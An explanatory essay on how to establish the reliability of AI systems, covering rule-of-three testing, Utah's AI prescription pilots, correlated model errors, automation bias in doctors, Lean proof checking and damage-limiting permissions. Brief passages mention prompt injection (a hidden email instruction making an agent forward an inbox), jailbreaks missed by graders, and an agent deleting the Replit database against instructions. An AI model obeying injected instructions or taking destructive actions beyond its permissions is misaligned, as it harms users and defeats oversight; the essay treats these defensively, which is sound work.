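(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

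p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With no failures, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4,600 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 460,000 |

The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But a system has to be much better than its target to pass this kind of test reliably. If its true failure rate is exactly 1%, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a failure rate of about 0.035%, or 28 times lower.

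For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Showing that a system has less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the FAA's limit, would take about three billion hours of testing without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for 1,000 machines running at once.

Language models can get through trials much faster. A service that handles a million questions a day produces 300,000 answers in about seven hours, but checking them takes far longer. If an expert takes five minutes per answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours and 300,000 take 25,000 hours, more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

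### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the same patient numbers but mentions only one physician in the first stage and differs on the frequency of the later reviews.

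By the rule of three, a clean record for 100 patients would put the error rate below about 3%, and one for 500 would put it below 0.6%. However, the pilot can move on without a clean record. According to ABC News, each move requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%, and with 25 in 500, about 7%. Not every disagreement is an error, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams.

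The rule of three does apply to serious adverse events, because the pilot allows none. But physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, so they are partly responsible for any lack of harm there. Only the later stages test the AI prescribing alone. If the 500 patients include the first 100, the AI will have prescribed alone for 400, and having no serious adverse events among them would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.75%.

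Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. Agreement in 96 out of 100 cases would put the upper limit on the disagreement rate at about 9%, while agreement in 9,600 out of 10,000 would put it at 4.3%.

These limits would be too weak for many medicines, but the pilot is narrow. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that it is limited to adults without severe acne and offers only treatments applied to the skin. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and a poor choice will usually do little harm. Because the system's inputs and outputs are so limited, 500 patients cover much more of what it might do than 500 conversations would for a general chatbot. The greater danger is probably a patient whose skin problem is not acne,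 and 500 cases might include few such patients or none.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the arrangement is not a state endorsement of Nolla's use of AI. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives the company a reason to look for errors that the reviews might miss.

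An earlier Utah pilot shows how a low average error rate can hide a higher rate in one group of prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, requires physicians to review the first 250 in each group. Finding no errors in one group's 250 reviews would put that group's error rate below 1.2%. Finding none across ten groups would put the overall rate below 0.12%, but only for that mix of prescriptions. If the AI made errors in 1% of one group's renewals, it would still have an 8% chance of making none in the 250 reviewed.

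### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

The classic arguments about these limits come from research on conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

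Engineers can also repair each fault they find and use the trend in failure rates to predict the reliability of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this with data from six experimental programs. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a system that processes ten inputs a second would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The program that improved fastest would need about 45,000 years to reach its last necessary repair.

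Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. A model that a hospital consults once a day seems to fit this exception, but they point out that somebody also has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

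Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. Between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

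A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. Gaining confidence in the repair through testing requires another long run of the system.

Testers also cannot assume that software will work on inputs similar to the ones they tried. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five, but a program that handles two inputs correctly may fail on one between them. Language models have the same problem, since a small change in wording can change an answer.

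Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still holds, although faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough simulated trials, the main doubt becomes whether the test software works and recognises wrong outputs. They also reject the fixed limits that other authors had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can collect.

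### What other evidence can add

A developer rarely starts with no knowledge of a system's error rate. Suppose earlier versions lead the developer to think there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. After 300 trials with no errors, the chance that the rate is 1 in 100 falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The expected error rate, averaged over both possibilities, is then about 1 in 6,400, far below the 1% limit from the rule of three.

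The improvement depends heavily on the designers' starting beliefs. If they had thought the two possibilities equally likely, the expected failure rate after the same tests would be about 1 in 1,700. They also can't learn from 300 clean trials that the good version fails once in 2,000 uses.

Evidence about how engineers built a system can help in another way. Littlewood and Strigini argue in 2011 that good practice and formal proofs mainly support the claim that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. This gives the calculation

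chance of failure = chance that a dangerous fault exists × failure rate if one does

If the design evidence leaves a 1% chance of a fault, and testing shows that any such fault would cause failure in no more than 0.1% of uses, the overall chance of failure is at most about 0.001%. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 300,000 trials without a failure, but with the design evidence about 3,000 may be enough.

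The 1% figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help, and that nobody systematically records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". Suppose one analysis in 100 is badly mistaken, and the systems approved by these mistaken analyses fail once every 100,000 hours. Even if every other system is perfect, the average failure rate is then one in 10 million hours, 100 times the FAA's limit.

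Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who simply follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But he thinks quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but says the limit is not low enough for systems such as avionics.

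Design evidence is much less useful for language models than for conventional software. Nobody can credibly claim a 99% chance that a general-purpose model contains no dangerous faults, because such models are known to hallucinate. The argument works better for simple software around a model, such as a program that rejects any drug missing from an approved list. Engineers can inspect that program line by line, but it does not catch cases where the model chooses the wrong drug from the list.

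### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raised the same problem before language models did. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars were no worse would take

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To show that cars with a 20% lower death rate really were better than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Much less driving is enough to compare injuries, because they are far more common.

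Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since collected much of this evidence by carrying passengers. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than it estimated for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

This is strong evidence about injuries, because reductions that large would be hard to explain by luck or by modest errors in the comparison. The evidence on deaths was much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 127 million miles of human driving would result in about 1.4 deaths, so a fleet no safer than the average human driver would have about a 25% chance of driving that far without one.

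The comparison also depends on an estimate of how often people crash, since drivers do not report every minor collision. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a self-driving car could beat it and still be no safer than a careful taxi driver. Results from the places where Waymo operated do not show how its cars would perform on icy country roads.

Waymo expanded gradually, which let it collect evidence while few people were exposed to the risk. Utah's pilot takes the same approach. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that regulators could openly set a less strict requirement for a new system at first. This makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk, which is more honest than pretending that early tests have shown the system to be extremely safe.

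### Why the evidence is weaker for language models

A wrong answer from a language model may look exactly like a right one, whereas a crash is usually easy to recognise. The questions people ask a model can also change within days, much faster than the roads in a city change.

The first problem is that people may start using the model for questions the test didn't cover. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 questions about adult patients and finds no errors, which puts the error rate below 0.1%. Staff then begin asking about children, and these questions make up 1% of the total. If the model gets a tenth of them wrong, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, which is as much as the upper limit from the test. Testing on more questions about adults would not have revealed these errors.

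Model updates create a similar difficulty. A clinic that asks ten questions a day needs 300 days to collect 3,000 answers, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months. Results for the old model are still useful as prior evidence about the new one, since successive versions have much in common. But as with software repairs, an update that improves most answers can introduce errors in others.

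The clinic could reuse its 3,000 questions to test each new model, and this works well until the questions appear in a model's training data. If half of them had, only 1,500 trials would give useful evidence about new questions, and the limit would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Asking 300 questions in ten wordings each would also raise the limit, because the 3,000 answers would not be independent.

Automated graders make large tests affordable, but they also make mistakes. If a grader misses a share *m* of the real errors, a test in which it finds none gives a limit of

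3 ÷ (n × (1 − m))

If the grader misses 24% of errors, about the share of successful jailbreaks that FAR.AI's grader missed, the upper limit on the error rate after 3,000 trials rises from 0.1% to 0.13%. This correction assumes that the grader misses errors at random. If the grader and the model share a misconception, the grader will miss every error that results from it, however many trials the hospital runs.

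False alarms matter more as real errors become rarer. Suppose a model makes three errors in 300,000 answers and the grader wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as errors. The grader will flag about 3,000 correct answers along with the three real errors, so people have to check about 1,000 flagged answers for every error they find.

None of these corrections accounts for attackers. The rule of three applies only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and attackers search for inputs that testing missed.

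### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Ordinary testing records only whether each answer was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating the probability that it will produce a harmful answer. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will probably pass a single trial, but it is much more worrying than one that the model always refuses.

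The method looks for a pattern in the most dangerous queries. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability *p* of the harmful output and convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of scores at least that high. According to the statistical theory of extreme values, these points should lie roughly on a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

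For example, suppose the worst query in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln *p* by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst of 10,000 queries would therefore have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

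Jones and colleagues tested the method with automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the query-set sizes they tried. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. The lower rate is useful because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

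They also forecast how often a query would have a high chance of producing the harmful output when no query in the test had such a chance. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six or seven, while the simpler method was typically off by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, because calculating this takes little compute. A model can express the same dangerous information in many ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller test that sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Searching for a keyword is still only an approximation, because an answer can contain the right keyword and be useless.

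Jones and colleagues also found that many small risks could add up to a large one, even when each query rarely succeeded. Their forecasts of the total risk were less accurate, typically off by a factor of about 20.

The experiments used sets of queries at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would be extremely expensive. They also kept the kind of query the same throughout and did not study attackers who adapt to a model's answers.

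The study covered misuse and harmful choices by models, not hallucination. A hospital could try the same approach by estimating how likely a model is to give a wrong dose in answer to each of 1,000 questions. This would help find questions the model had answered correctly only by luck. But the hospital would still need to know the right doses. And if its forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten, it could not tell an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

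## Backup models, human review and automatic checking

A system can be more dependable than the language model inside it if something catches the model's errors before they do harm. A second model or a human reviewer can do this, but both catch fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest, because they often make the same mistakes as the first model or accept its mistakes. Automatic proof checkers work far better, but only where people can state exactly what counts as a right answer. Designers can also limit how much damage an uncaught error does.

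### Redundancy and shared blind spots

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%). But suppose one error in 200 is so misleading that it gets past any check of this kind. Each check can still miss only 1% overall, but about 0.5% of errors now get past both, which is 50 times as many. Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly reduce that figure.

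Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and goes with the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, an engineer who edits a newsletter on embedded software. Each version was extremely reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than if their failures had been unrelated. A plausible reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

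Voting can still help when failures are partly related, but the benefit can't be calculated by multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the highest levels of reliability, because the tests would take far too long, as they do when measuring a single program's reliability.

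Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well be less independent than versions written by 27 programmers.

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which means that better models may not make better backups. One Google model and one from the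 company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Suppose two models each get 10% of such questions wrong, and the system passes a question to a person whenever they disagree. If their errors were unrelated and their wrong answers random, they would agree on a wrong answer in 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.33%, of cases. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and on those it picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The system then lets through wrong answers in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of cases. The backup catches 70% of the first model's errors, compared with 97% in the first case.

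Adding more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote. Each weaker model's vote also counted as much as the best model's, which a better design would change.

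A backup is more useful if it works differently from the model. For example, a search of a court database does not invent plausible case names, as chatbots tend to. The British nuclear regulator's demand for a backup that is not computer-based follows similar reasoning.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a task consists of tiny, well-defined steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out a whole solution succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

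The researchers gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each run received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. It kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

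Suppose each vote has a probability *p* of being right, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is first to get *k* votes ahead is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per vote, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle without an error |
|---|---|---|
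| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting. The system completed the puzzle without error.

The formula assumes that a wrong answer on one vote does not make the same wrong answer more likely on the next. This assumption roughly held. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. But in the full run, a few positions had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. If a wrong move had been more likely than the right one at even one position, more voting would have made failure more likely.

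Few real tasks divide this cleanly. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every position had one right move, so the system could count votes by matching identical answers, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next run needed. By contrast, the right step in treating a patient may depend on something the patient mentioned a month ago, and two good doctors may take different steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some problems may resist being divided up, and that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They are also working on systems in which models divide up the task themselves. These have shown promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that task also has exact answers.

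The method seems best suited to long, repetitive work such as moving records from one format to another. It might also suit the routine parts of a larger job, with people handling the rest.

### How much a human reviewer catches

If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who checks every answer and catches 90% of the errors reduces the error rate to 0.1%. But reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If this reviewer did so with 0.5% of right answers, the final error rate would be about 0.6%. If the model were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to about 0.5%.

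The assumption that a reviewer catches 90% of errors is also optimistic. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted to. The advice was correct on every case for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors on three cases for the other half.

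Doctors given correct AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover six cases, three of which contained wrong advice for the second group. If the wrong advice affected only those three, the difference in them was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, so the difference may have been even larger among those who read the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

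Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The rates for wrong suggestions would be far too low for a hospital that relied on radiologists to catch the AI's errors, though the system was simulated and radiologists may trust real products more or less.

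Some errors that look like overreliance are mistakes the doctor would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations where doctors could see it, and they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In another 47 consultations, the AI's suggestion was wrong but hidden from the doctor, who still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%). The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The overlap when the suggestion was hidden suggests that many of the same cases mislead both people and models, and so that a doctor is not a fully independent check even before reading the AI's answer.

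People who recognise an AI's error may still act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainee radiologists given wrong AI estimates still followed the AI when choosing what to do next for the patient in 19.4% of the cases in which they classified the scan correctly. A hospital that tested only whether its staff read scans correctly would miss these errors.

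### Rare errors and better review

Reviewers can become worse at catching errors as a model improves. Someone who checks 50 answers a day will see an error about every two days if the model is wrong 1% of the time, but only about once a month if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. That reviewer gets little practice in recognising errors, and careful checking almost never seems to achieve anything. In experiments, people searching images for a target missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were always right, to build the readers' trust before the errors began, but the study had no comparison group without those ten correct suggestions.

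Suppose a hospital's model improves from a 1% error rate to 0.1%, while its reviewers go from catching 90% of errors to catching 50%. The error rate after review falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. Patients are still better off, but a tenfold improvement in the model has only halved the errors that reach them.

Showing reviewers how reliable an AI's advice is can help them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw a traffic light and a numerical rating for each piece of advice. The rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4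 to 13.9).

This is more useful than telling doctors to be careful, because it directs their attention to particular cases. However, the gain might be quite small, and the trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The design also depends on the three models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor may get a green light for bad advice, which could be worse than having no light.

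*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. A link to the exact sentence in a patient's record is therefore probably more useful than a persuasive explanation.

Organisations can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real cases, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays. This also gives reviewers some practice, but somebody has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them. Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the model's, which protects them from its influence but takes as long as doing the work without AI. Reviewing a sample, as in the later stage of Utah's acne pilot, takes much less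 work and can measure the error rate, but a random 10% sample catches at most about 10% of the errors.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, an automatic checker can review proofs in place of a person. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checking is done by Lean's *kernel*, which is much smaller than the software around it. The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how many bad proofs they wrote first.

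A model that usually fails can still be good enough at proving theorems if an automatic checker can verify its proofs. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one proof is valid, and the checker will identify it. A doctor given 500 suggested diagnoses, five of them correct, would have no such checker to pick out the correct ones.

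In 2026, Anthropic used this approach to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

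The agents were unreliable. In early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. The failures wasted time and money but did not make the final proof less certain, because Lean checked all of it.

The company Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published articles and 34 more noteworthy problems. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification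 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof of one important theorem had to take a different route from the published argument. Experts had studied the original proof for decades, which suggests that human review can miss errors even after long scrutiny.

### What a proof checker cannot check

A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean that look right but allow *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no valid proof of it exists. A misstatement that was true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept its proof.

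Anthropic guarded against this by having a program confirm that its statement matched the one in Lean's standard library, which human experts check. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks Axiom's proof is itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a list with a mistake would probably be false and so impossible to prove.

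"Checked in Lean" can also mean that something less than the main result was checked. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems published with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A valid formal proof also does not show that the written argument beside it is sound, because an AI translating a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace it without saying so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one.

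The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the underlying bug.

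Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared such checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that then breaks down too. But soon afterwards, an OpenAI researcher used AI to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one the search found. This is good evidence that checking proofs with both helps, even though doing so failed once. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October users could run their proofs through four additional kernels. One comes with a proof that it is consistent. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's software is unlikely to affect both.

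Some software has a specification exact enough for this kind of checking. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted a widely used compression program into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input, which testing could not show. A hospital could prove that its dose calculator never gives a dose above a stated maximum.

Nobody can write a complete formal definition of a correct diagnosis or a sound legal judgement. A diagnosis depends on evidence that the doctor may not have yet, and two courts can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts. A program can check that a quotation from a case is accurate, but not that the case supports the argument.

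### Limiting the damage

Some errors will get past every check, so designers also need to limit their consequences, for example by giving the model narrow permissions. If a customer service agent can refund at most $50 per customer and $1,000 a day, its mistaken refunds cannot exceed $1,000 a day, whatever the error. These limits have to be in ordinary software outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction, as the deletion of the Replit database showed.

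Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can gain. If an agent that summarises email cannot send any, a hidden instruction in a message cannot make it forward the inbox to a stranger. The instruction could still make the summary false, but that is usually a smaller problem. Buzzard took a similar precaution by running Anthropic's 13 million lines of code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a harmful program could not reach the rest of his computer. Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into tiny steps makes it easier to limit permissions, because each run of the model needs to see and affect very little.

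Making actions reversible gives people time to notice errors. An agent can move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next morning instead of sending it immediately. The delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the problem during that time. Some actions, such as giving a patient a drug, cannot be made reversible and need a stricter check beforehand.

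A *fallback mode* lets work continue without the model, perhaps by using a simpler program or having staff do the job by hand. It would have helped companies that depended on Claude Fable 5 when it was suspended. Hallucinations come without warning, so something outside the model has to trigger the switch, such as a sudden rise in the number of answers that pharmacists correct. Staff also need to practise working without the model, or they may be too slow when it fails.

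Limiting what an agent can do makes it less useful, so a company can reasonably start with narrow permissions and widen them as it gathers evidence. Such limits help little when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. In those cases, protection depends on the safeguards against jailbreaks.
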